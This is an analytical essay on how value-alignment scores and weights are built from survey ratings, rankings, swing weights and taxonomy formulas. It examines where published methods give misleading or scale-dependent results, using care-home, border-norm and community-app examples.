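In the version with 21 portraits, benevolence and self-direction have two portraits each. Suppose someone answers "very much like me" (6) and "a little like me" (3) for benevolence, and "somewhat like me" (4) twice for self-direction. Benevolence averages 4.5 and self-direction 4. But if "somewhat like me" expresses nearly as much similarity as "like me", they could be coded as 5 and 5.5. This would raise self-direction's average to 5, above benevolence, without changing the order of the six possible answers.

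Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, researchers should not calculate means from them. But he saw little point in banning the practice, because it often led to "fruitful results". He recommended caution because the error depends on how unequal the steps between ranks are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and criticise software designers for using the scale types to guide the choice of statistics. They think this ignores both early objections to the types and decades of progress in data analysis.

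Some evidence suggests that averaging value ratings is reasonable, at least for groups. The two main questionnaires use different answer scales, so their results would probably diverge if the steps between answers were badly unequal. The European Social Survey documentation compares the average importance of the ten values in each questionnaire and reports a correlation of 0.95 for a sample of Israeli students and 0.99 for German students. Agreement about individuals was weaker. Among the Israeli students, the correlation between the two measures of the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. The numbers are therefore less reliable for an agent that represents one person than for a simulation that needs only the average priorities of a population.

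The ratings are still not a ratio scale, because coding the answers from 1 to 6 is a convention. Coding them from 0 to 5 would work just as well for most research, but it can change the decisions of an agent that uses the ratings as weights. Suppose option A serves care, option B serves autonomy and efficiency, and someone rates these three values at 4, 3 and 2. The agent favours option B by 5 to 4. After recoding, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the options tie.

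### Centring on a person's own mean

People also use the answer scale differently. Some rate most values as highly important, while others stay near the middle. For the European Social Survey, Schwartz recommends correcting for this by measuring how important each value is to a person relative to that person's other values, because, he argues, behaviour depends on trade-offs between values.

One way to do this is centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings.

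| Respondent | Care | Autonomy | Efficiency | Average | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1, 0, −1 |

Centring makes the two respondents identical, which is an improvement if the first merely likes high numbers. But it doesn't remove all differences in how people use the scale. Someone who answers 6, 4 and 2, for example, ends up with 2, 0 and −2. Schwartz treats such differences in spread as real, arguing that some people distinguish more sharply between their values than others do.

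GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing people's priorities and for correlating values with other variables. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016) specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

Centring also removes any real difference in how much people care about values overall. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that people with a high average rating may be more strongly guided by values in their lives. In survey data from 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, a person's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about themselves. Centring reduced the correlation between valuing self-direction and having a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11, but reduced the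 correlation between valuing tradition and being religious only from 0.33 to 0.30.

These results don't rule out Schwartz's explanation. People who tend to give high answers may rate both their values and their well-being highly, which would produce a correlation even if the two were otherwise unrelated. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre value ratings.

Centred scores are harder to interpret than the original ratings. The correlation between tradition and good health, for example, was −0.10 with the original ratings and −0.22 after centring. A high centred score for tradition implies lower centred scores for other values, so the stronger negative correlation may partly reflect values such as stimulation, which correlated positively with health.

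The main danger for agent designers is using centred scores as weights. With weights of 1, 0 and −1, option A scores 1 and option B scores −1. The agent treats efficiency as something to avoid, even though the first respondent rated it 4 out of 6. A centred score of zero means that a value is of average importance to that person, not that it is unimportant. Centred scores are suitable for finding people with similar priorities, but not for weighted sums.

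### Weights made from a ranking

Some methods calculate weights directly from a ranking. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, wanted to help authorities choose which norms to adopt. They give each value v a utility:

u(v) = ε + the utilities of the values ranked immediately below v

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each value to prevent ties. A norm's utility is the sum of the utilities of the values it promotes, minus those of the values it demotes. The program looks for the compatible set of norms with the highest total utility.

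The random numbers can do more than break ties. If ε were always 1, care, autonomy and efficiency would have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and options A and B would both score 3. With random numbers, A wins if the number drawn for care is higher than the one drawn for efficiency, so the choice is effectively a coin toss.

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, criticise this earlier method using the example of an airport border. One norm lets everyone cross freely and promotes free movement. Six others, such as requiring a passport or a security check, promote safety. Free crossing is incompatible with all six, some of which duplicate each other, so the authority can adopt either free crossing or up to three safety norms.

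Suppose the society prefers free movement to safety. With ε set to 1, free movement has a utility of 2 and safety has a utility of 1. The three safety norms have a total utility of 3, so they are chosen over the one free movement norm, which has 2, although they serve the less important value. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call such norms "mediocre". They do nothing for the most important values, but their small utilities add up.

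The border example is a weak illustration because it leaves out demotion. In a similar example in the 2018 paper, free crossing fully demotes safety and the checks fully demote free movement. If the same is true here, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each check scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the original method would choose free crossing after all.

A problem arises when minor norms that don't affect the top value together outweigh one that does. For example, a care home might be able to afford either a rule that a nurse must be on duty at night or four rules that each save a little time. If care has a utility of 3 and efficiency a utility of 1, the four rules total 4 and the nurse rule only 3. A few more minor rules on the list of candidates could outweigh almost any important one.

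The later method for choosing norms about rubbish has a related weakness. If civility counted 1.1 times as much as timeliness instead of twice as much, the ranking of the values would be the same, but the total for the winning norm would fall from 0.3 to −0.06.

### Rankings that never add up

To avoid mediocre norms, Serramia and colleagues propose a method that uses only the order of the values. It works in three steps:

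1. The program groups the norms by the value they promote and puts the groups in the same order as the values.
2. It ranks individual norms by a rule known as lex-cel, short for lexicographic excellence. For each norm, it counts appearances in the top group, then in the second group, and so on. It compares these counts from left to right, as a dictionary compares letters.
3. It compares sets of norms in the same way, by counting how many norms of the highest rank each set contains, then how many of the next rank.

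In the border example, free crossing has the counts (1, 0) and each safety norm has (0, 1), so a set of three safety norms has (0, 3). A set containing only free crossing still ranks higher, because the first numbers are compared first. A norm that promoted both values would have (1, 1) in the second step and rank above free crossing.

This result passes the test of meaningfulness for an ordinal scale, because no change that preserves the order of the values can affect it. The program can also write the same ranking as weights, which lets ordinary optimisation software find the best set without comparing all 128 combinations of the seven norms. Free crossing gets a weight of 7 and each of the six safety norms gets 1, so the safety norms together can never outweigh free crossing. With 20 safety norms, free crossing would need a weight of 21. Its weight therefore depends on the number of safety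 norms and doesn't measure how much anyone cares about free movement.

With one norm for each of three values, the same rule produces weights of 4, 2 and 1. A developer who uses these weights for care, autonomy and efficiency guarantees that autonomy and efficiency can never outweigh care, even together. The developer may have thought of the numbers as a neutral way to write down the ranking.

That guarantee is also a drawback, because no amount of a lower-ranked value can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one. If free movement ranks above safety, a single norm that promotes free movement would outweigh a thousand that promote safety. The 2020 version also records only whether a norm promotes a value, so if care ranks above autonomy, a tiny improvement in care would outweigh a large improvement in autonomy. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) extends the approach with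 labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion, which let a decision maker separate slight effects from strong ones without putting a number on either.

The number of norms still matters when values are equally important. If free movement and safety tie, the method selects three safety norms over the single norm of free crossing because there are more of them. The method prevents some double counting, for example by not adopting both halves of a more general norm, but someone who drafts many separate safety norms can still influence the result.

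Serramia and colleagues recommend the qualitative method partly because people find it easier to supply labels than numerical degrees. That is a good reason to ask for labels, but it doesn't show that people accept the consequences of using them. Someone who ranks care above efficiency may still want to give up a little care to save a lot of time. Deriving utilities from a ranking means assuming exchange rates that nobody has stated, while using the lexicographic method means assuming that no exchange is acceptable. If the program has only a ranking, the lexicographic assumption is easier to explain to the people affected, but it is also more extreme.

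### Earning the numbers

Osman and d'Inverno allow importance to be either a number or an order. They acknowledge that people may find a partial order more intuitive, but use numbers in their examples because they are easier to compute with. They suggest that software could convert people's orders into numbers. Ease of computation is a reasonable ground for choosing a data format, but it doesn't give the numbers a meaning. A conversion would have to choose between weights like 4, 2, 1 and 5, 4, 3, which give the same order. Their rule for averaging importances also requires more than an order.

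Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several aims, have a better justification for using numbers. They ask people what they would give up to get something else. One common procedure produces swing weights, which measure the value of moving from the worst available outcome to the best. Suppose the older man and his family are comparing care plans:

| Measure | Worst plan | Best plan | Points for the swing | Weight |
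|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls per year | 6 | 2 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Outings alone per week | 0 | 5 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Weekly cost | €500 | €300 | 40 | 0.20 |

The analyst asks the decision maker to imagine a plan with six falls, no outings and a cost of €500, and to choose the one measure they would most want to improve to its best level. They choose falls, so that improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points. They judge going from no outings to five to be worth 60% as much, so it gets 60 points, and the cost saving gets 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives the weights.

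These weights are on a ratio scale. A swing that makes no difference gets 0, and a swing that gets 50 is half as valuable as one that gets 100. To score a plan, the program multiplies each weight by how far the plan gets from the worst outcome toward the best.

Swing weights apply only to the range of outcomes that people considered when setting them. Suppose the family rejects the riskiest plans, and the rest lead to either two or three falls a year. The swing is now one fall a year instead of four. If every fall matters equally, this swing is worth 25 points, and the weights become 0.20 for falls, 0.48 for outings and 0.32 for cost. Safety now ranks last instead of first, even though each fall matters as much as before.

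Keeping the old weights would lead to a bad choice. For example, one plan might result in two falls and one outing, and another plan at the same cost in three falls and five outings. One fewer fall is worth 25 points and four more outings are worth 48, so the family should prefer the second plan. A program that applied the old weights to the new range would give the first plan 0.50 for safety and the second 0.24 for its extra outings, and would recommend the first.

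Survey ratings can't replace this procedure even if their steps are perfectly equal, because the questions don't mention a range of outcomes.

Published methods can also go wrong when the range changes. Serramia and colleagues let an authority set weights for cost, for the values that norms promote and for how many proposed norms the chosen ones represent. Their formula divides cost by the available budget, so if the budget doubles and the weights stay the same, each euro counts half as much. It also divides the score for values by the total utility of all the candidate norms, so adding candidates with positive utility reduces the contribution of every existing norm.

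The analyst can check the weights with trade-off questions. By the family's original answers, preventing one fall is worth 25 points, about as much as two outings. It is also worth €125 a week, since a saving of €200 gets 40 points. The analyst can ask the family whether they would pay that much to prevent one fall a year. If they refuse to pay even €50, at least one of their answers needs revising. A ranking is much harder to check this way because it is compatible with almost any answer about amounts.

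A third procedure uses lotteries. The analyst offers a choice between a plan that is sure to give the best result for falls and the worst for everything else, and a gamble that gives the best result on every measure with probability p and the worst on every measure otherwise. If the family finds the two equally attractive when p is 0.5, the weight for falls is 0.5, provided that the values of the separate improvements add up. The resulting utilities are on an interval scale, so their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Analysts usually give the worst plan 0 and the best 1. The answers may also reflect how people feel about gambling.

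All three procedures take time and rely on hypothetical choices. Some people will also refuse to trade certain values at all, and a constraint would represent their view better than a very large weight. But not every decision requires a full set of weights. To choose between options A and B, the care service only has to decide whether it would give up what A offers in care for what B offers in autonomy and efficiency.

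## When does an alignment score mean something?

An alignment score does more than help a care service choose between two options. It puts a number on how well someone's behaviour agrees with a value system. Osman and d’Inverno calculate one from the property nodes of a taxonomy. They multiply the importance I of each condition by its satisfaction degree s, add up the results and divide by the number of conditions n:

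score = (I₁s₁ + … + Iₙsₙ) / n

In their example, a mutual-aid community has incentives to volunteer and rules that spread tasks evenly. Balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and an even workload has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

### Three scores for one community

Osman and d'Inverno call this a weighted average, but a weighted average would divide by the total weight, 1.5, and give 0.633. Their formula divides by the number of conditions, so even a condition with an importance of 0 can change the score. The single mothers' taxonomy contains such a condition, its third. A developer may remove it, but if it stays, the formula divides by 3.

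| Calculation | Score | Score for perfect behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the two relevant conditions | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| Divide by the total importance | 0.633 | 1 |
| Keep the condition with zero importance | 0.317 | 0.5 |

These choices affect any use of the score by itself, but they don't affect comparisons between two behaviours under the same taxonomy, because both scores have the same divisor. If an app warned every community that scored below 0.5, it would warn this one under two of the three calculations. Comparisons between communities are also unreliable, because a group that gives both conditions an importance of 0.4 can't score above 0.4 with the published formula, however fairly its members behave.

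Dividing by the total importance solves that problem but creates another when a group opposes some conditions. Importances of 0.8 and −0.8 add up to zero, so the program can't divide by their total.

The alignment score also depends on the range of the satisfaction degrees. The general formula assumes a range from 0 to 1, but the formulas for individual conditions go from −1 to 1. Suppose a group strongly opposes a condition and gives it an importance of −1. Members who avoid the behaviour completely score nothing for it if the lowest satisfaction is 0, but a full point if the lowest is −1.

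### How a maximum can change the winner

Before a program can combine a ratio of offers to requests with a measure of workload, it has to convert both to a common scale. This conversion, called normalisation, usually requires someone to choose a maximum.

Their printed condition for give and take rewards the wrong behaviour, so let R be offers divided by requests instead. For communities with at least as many offers as requests, the satisfaction degree is:

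satisfaction = (R − 1) / (max R − 1)

Communities X and Y both give the two conditions an importance of 1.

| Community | R | Workload satisfaction | Score if max R is 3 | Score if max R is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Raising max R above about 4.3 moves the lead from X to Y, although nobody in either community has done anything differently. A developer who set the maximum at 11 to allow for a few very generous members would probably not expect that choice to decide which community counts as fairer.

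The ranking reverses because the same importance now covers a range five times as wide, so each extra offer counts a fifth as much. To keep the original trade-off, the developer would have to make give-and-take five times as important as workload. With importances of 1 for give-and-take and 0.2 for workload, X leads again, 0.07 to 0.05. Swing weights need the same adjustment when the range of outcomes changes.

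The threshold for an even workload has a similar effect. If three volunteers do 5, 4 and 3 tasks, a threshold of 0.25 gives a satisfaction degree of 0.67, while a threshold of 0.1 gives 0.17.

### Scores that average changes

Sierra and colleagues score a norm by averaging an agent's preferences for each new state over the previous one, across many simulated paths. This requires cardinal preferences, because an average depends on the sizes of the differences. Combining several values also requires a change of 0.3 for security to matter as much as a change of 0.3 for privacy, and combining several people's preferences requires one person's 0.3 to mean the same as another's. Limiting all preferences to a range from −1 to 1 doesn't guarantee this, since one person may use 1 for a shorter queue and another only for a life saved.

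Sierra and colleagues compared three tax rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds. One rule, an incremental tax, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. In a test where the first player always cooperated and the second chose at random, this tax ranked first when the first player was strongly committed to equality and last when that player cared only about their own gain.

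They report only the order of the taxes, but the difference behind the first result is probably tiny. If the second player cooperates in half of the rounds, the players end up with 30 and 75 without a tax (an inequality of 0.60), or 15 and 35 with the incremental tax (0.57). Averaged over ten rounds, this difference changes the score by about 0.003. In a game of 100 rounds, it would change the score by about 0.0003, even though the players would end up just as unequal. Such scores are therefore comparable only between simulations of the same length.

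These scores also measure improvement rather than how good the resulting situation is. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) apply a similar formula to a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. The rule "always drive slowly" scores 0 for safety because the car stays safe and nothing changes. "Drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The right rule scores higher, but a car that remained in the accident state would also score 0. Barez and Torr acknowledge that their method lacks empirical validation and that preferences may not be additive.

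### Four conditions for a meaningful score

A single score is meaningful only if it meets four conditions, and no representation discussed so far has been shown to meet them all.

| Condition | What can meet it | What does not, or has not been shown to |
|---|---|---|
| Valid grounding: the satisfaction degree rises when people who hold the value would say it should | Conditions that these people have checked against real cases | uHelp's printed condition for give and take; the hospital's formulas |
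| Comparable satisfaction: equal differences matter equally within a value, and the weights account for differences between scales | Measures with a stated worst and best outcome, scored by how much each step matters | Degrees with an arbitrary maximum; promote and demote labels |
| Justified weights: the weights reflect trade-offs that people accept | Swing weights and other answers to trade-off questions | Rankings, survey ratings and equal weights chosen by default |
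| Stable results: scoring the same behaviour again gives nearly the same number | A fixed formula applied to stored counts | Language-model judges, or human ratings that nobody has repeated |

Rankings and hard constraints avoid some of these requirements, because they can guide a choice without producing a total.

The study at Hospital del Mar could provide evidence of valid grounding, because its software will search for formulas that match clinicians' judgements. But the design Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published includes the clinicians' answer among the inputs a formula may use, so the simplest perfect formula would return that answer. This is presumably a slip. Even with it corrected, a fair test would need cases that the software had not used to find the formula.

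Even if a formula predicted all the clinicians' "promote" and "demote" labels, an action that scores 0.8 wouldn't necessarily promote autonomy twice as much as one that scores 0.4.

Learned scores can also be hard to compare across values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the scores for each value from experts' comparisons, and their model assumes that a larger difference in score makes experts more likely to prefer the higher-scoring option. A unit of score so defined reflects how reliably experts can tell two options apart, not how much the difference matters. For example, every expert might agree that one route uses slightly less fuel, even though hardly any driver would care.

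*Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2009) repeats a warning from decision analysis that confusing weights with importance is a "critical mistake".

Stability is easy to achieve for uHelp because the same counts always produce the same score. It is harder for the importances, which a group might rate differently a month later. McKinlay and colleagues describe value alignment as a very unstable process and recommend regular monitoring throughout a system's lifetime. If a score falls, developers need to know whether the behaviour or the group's priorities have changed.

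### Have people checked such scores?

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* that researchers can interpret a score as alignment only if they define what it measures and provide evidence for that interpretation. They cite a review of 94 papers on AI value alignment, 79% of which neither defined nor described values.

Their own score comes from a questionnaire. They collected 1,429 items from earlier studies, edited these down to 274, asked seven experts to judge them, and used the responses of several hundred people to reduce the list to 13. Eight items, such as "can put itself in my shoes", measure whether a system seems to understand what matters to the user. The other five measure whether its actions reflect this understanding. One of these, "led me away from what I wanted", counts against the system.

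In a new sample of 259 people, both groups of items had a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.9, which means people answered the items within each group consistently. This doesn't show that they would give the same answers if asked again. Hegemann and colleagues did not repeat the questionnaire with the same people, because they expect perceptions to change with each interaction.

The items may also have split into two groups partly because of their wording. All eight items about understanding are positive statements, and all five about actions are negative. The researchers had removed the only positive item about actions because it fitted its group poorly. People who tend to agree with any statement, whatever they think of the system, could create some of this pattern.

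Another difficulty is telling values apart from competence. In one scenario, a travel assistant plans a trip to London, Ontario, for someone who meant London, England, and also ignores their budget. Users would rightly be disappointed, but confusing the two cities is a failure of competence rather than a disagreement about values. The score for actions correlated at 0.67 with users' trust in the system's reliability and competence.

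The questionnaire could still help test other scores. The developers of the home-care assistant could calculate an alignment score for several versions and check whether users of the higher-scoring versions feel that the assistant respects what matters to them. A persuasive assistant might get good ratings while steering people away from their values, so the developers would also need independent judgements of its actions.

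*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) gives several language models a written description of a value system and has them judge each other's answers in many scenarios. It then combines these judgements into a weighted consensus, with one score per model. The results closely matched those of human evaluators who judged the same models. This supports using the scores to compare models within the group, but it doesn't show whether even the highest-scoring model is aligned enough for a particular job.

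Kim and colleagues scored how strongly texts express a value and compared the scores with 2,000 human ratings. The scores differed from the ratings by 1.4 points on average, and were closer to them than the scores of four other language models in 60% to 79% of cases. This is good evidence that the scores measure the intensity of values in text, but a program that describes fairness well can still treat people unfairly.

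*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) comes closer to testing the values in an agent's behaviour. In one of its two human studies, participants watched what a simulated agent did and inferred how it ranked seven values. The researchers compared their answers with the agent's actual ranking and with 500 random rankings for each sequence of actions. They conclude that the agent's behaviour reflects its priorities. Beating random rankings is a fairly weak test, though, and recognising the order of the values doesn't validate the distances between their scores.

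None of these studies tests a score calculated from a value taxonomy or from averaged preference changes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also leave to future work the question of how well their model represents people's value-based decisions. The evidence therefore supports some ways of measuring perceptions, texts and relative performance, but it does not support the claim that a community with a score of 0.475 is about half as fair as it could be.

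### What a ranking can settle

Some comparisons don't need an exact score. If one option is at least as good as another on every value and better on at least one, it dominates the other and scores higher under any set of positive weights. Dominance also holds under any rescaling that preserves the order of options on each value, because it doesn't require comparing a degree of safety with a degree of autonomy.

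If people have ranked the values and the satisfaction degrees are comparable, a program can settle more cases. Put the values in order of importance, so that the admissible weights are those with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₘ ≥ 0 and a total of 1. Option a has satisfaction degrees a₁ to aₘ, and option b has b₁ to bₘ. For each k, let Dₖ be the difference between their running totals over the k most important values:

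Dₖ = (a₁ − b₁) + … + (aₖ − bₖ)

Option a scores at least as high as b under every admissible weighting exactly when none of these differences is negative. To prove this, write a's lead in terms of the running totals:

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₘ(aₘ − bₘ) = (w₁ − w₂)D₁ + … + (wₘ₋₁ − wₘ)Dₘ₋₁ + wₘDₘ

The two sides are equal because aᵢ − bᵢ appears in Dᵢ and in every later D, and the coefficients of those terms add up to wᵢ. The ranking ensures that no coefficient on the right is negative. If no D is negative either, a's lead can't be negative.

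Conversely, suppose some Dₖ is negative. The ranking allows a weight of 1/k on each of the first k values and 0 on the rest. With these weights, option a's lead is Dₖ/k, so b wins.

The result allows ties. If every value must have a positive weight and no two weights can be equal, all the coefficients are positive. Option a then wins outright whenever at least one D is positive and none is negative. The same mathematics applies to probabilities that people can only rank. *Decision Theory, Strict Ranking of Probabilities, and Statistical Dominance* (Kmietowicz and Pearman, 1984) extended an earlier analysis of that problem to strict rankings.

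Suppose the care service, with its ranking of care, autonomy and efficiency, compares two plans:

| Plan | Care | Autonomy | Efficiency | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6, 1.1, 1.4 |

Q is better for autonomy, so P doesn't dominate Q in the simple sense. But P's running total is always higher, so P wins under every set of weights that fits the ranking. The service therefore doesn't have to decide how much more important care is than autonomy.

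*Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* (Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth, 2005) shows that this test can settle many choices that simple dominance leaves open. In the paper's simplest model, whether an option has one feature is independent of whether it has the others. With two options and ten features, each equally likely to be present or absent, simple dominance settles about 11% of choices, while comparing running totals settles about 67%. Real options may be harder to compare, since a plan that is good for safety is often bad for autonomy.

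Running totals still depend on normalisation, because they add the satisfaction degrees of different values. Suppose communities X and Y both rank "give and take" above "workload". With max R at 3, X's running totals are 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0 and 0.5 for Y, so X scores higher under every admissible weighting. With max R at 11, X's totals fall to 0.1 and 0.3, and the ranking of values no longer determines which community scores higher.

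### Ranges and profiles

When the running totals don't settle a choice, a program can report the range of possible scores. Dividing each running total by the number of values counted so far gives a running average. If the values are ranked, the possible scores range from the lowest running average to the highest. P's running averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so its score lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Q's score lies between 0.47 and 0.6.

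These ranges overlap even though P scores higher than Q under any given weights. The overlap is misleading because P's 0.5 and Q's 0.6 come from different weights. A program should therefore also calculate the range of P's score minus Q's, using the same weights for both. Here that range is 0.03 to 0.2.

The home-care plans remain undecided even if the older man ranks safety above autonomy:

| Plan | Safety | Autonomy | Possible scores |
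|---|---|---|---|
| A: only with a carer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| B: alone on agreed routes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| C: alone whenever he likes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

Sarabando and Dias compare several rules for choosing in such cases. One selects the plan with the highest minimum score, which is B. Another selects the plan with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most its score could fall below the best alternative's. This is A, whose score is at most 0.15 below another plan's, compared with 0.30 for B and 0.40 for C. Both rules are reasonable, but it would be better to ask the man how much safety he would give up to go out alone, since neither rule can determine that.

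A profile keeps the values separate, so it would show that X does better on give and take and Y on workload, whether max R is 3 or 11. It also shows failures that an average can hide. With equal weights, a community with satisfaction degrees of 1 and 0 has the same score as one with 0.5 and 0.5, but in the first community one condition isn't met at all.

For an app such as uHelp, the original measurements may be clearer than satisfaction degrees. "Members made two offers for every request" needs no maximum, and people can judge it from their own experience. But a long profile leaves users to combine the numbers themselves, and some will look only at the figure that supports their view.

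### Rough guide or false precision?

Defenders of a single score can reply that it only has to help people choose between designs. If developers test two versions of uHelp with the same taxonomy and weights, the choice of divisor doesn't change which version scores higher. A rough score may also be better than an unstated impression, because other people can see how the developers calculated it and propose changes.

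Research on decision-making gives this argument some support. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found that three simple formulas for turning a ranking into weights were "surprisingly efficacious" at identifying the best option. The most accurate formula uses the centre of the set of weights consistent with the ranking, which for three values is about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. According to Sarabando and Dias, the outcome of using weights derived from a ranking is often not much worse than with precisely measured weights.

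But this evidence is about approximate weights and doesn't cover approximate groundings. In the usual simulations, researchers generate satisfaction degrees and a "true" set of weights, then check how often approximate weights select the same option. They assume the satisfaction degrees are correct. If uHelp's formula rewards greedy members, better weights will only make the app reward them more consistently.

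Critics can also point out that people rarely use a score only as its designers intended. A figure such as 0.475 looks like a measurement, and a manager may compare it with another community's score or set a target of 0.5. Rounding it to 0.5 wouldn't help, because the different divisors alone give results from 0.32 to 0.63. McKinlay and colleagues object more broadly that value alignment can't be described in terms of simple objectives.

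The defence is reasonable when a few people compare a few designs and can inspect the reasons for the result. It is much weaker when software searches thousands of designs for the highest score, because the winner is more likely to be one that the formula overrates. Developers can check a small comparison by recalculating it with other plausible maximums, thresholds and weights. If the same version of uHelp wins each time, they have a good reason to prefer it, provided members agree with the conditions. If the winner changes, they should show the members how each version affects both workload and give and take, and let them choose.
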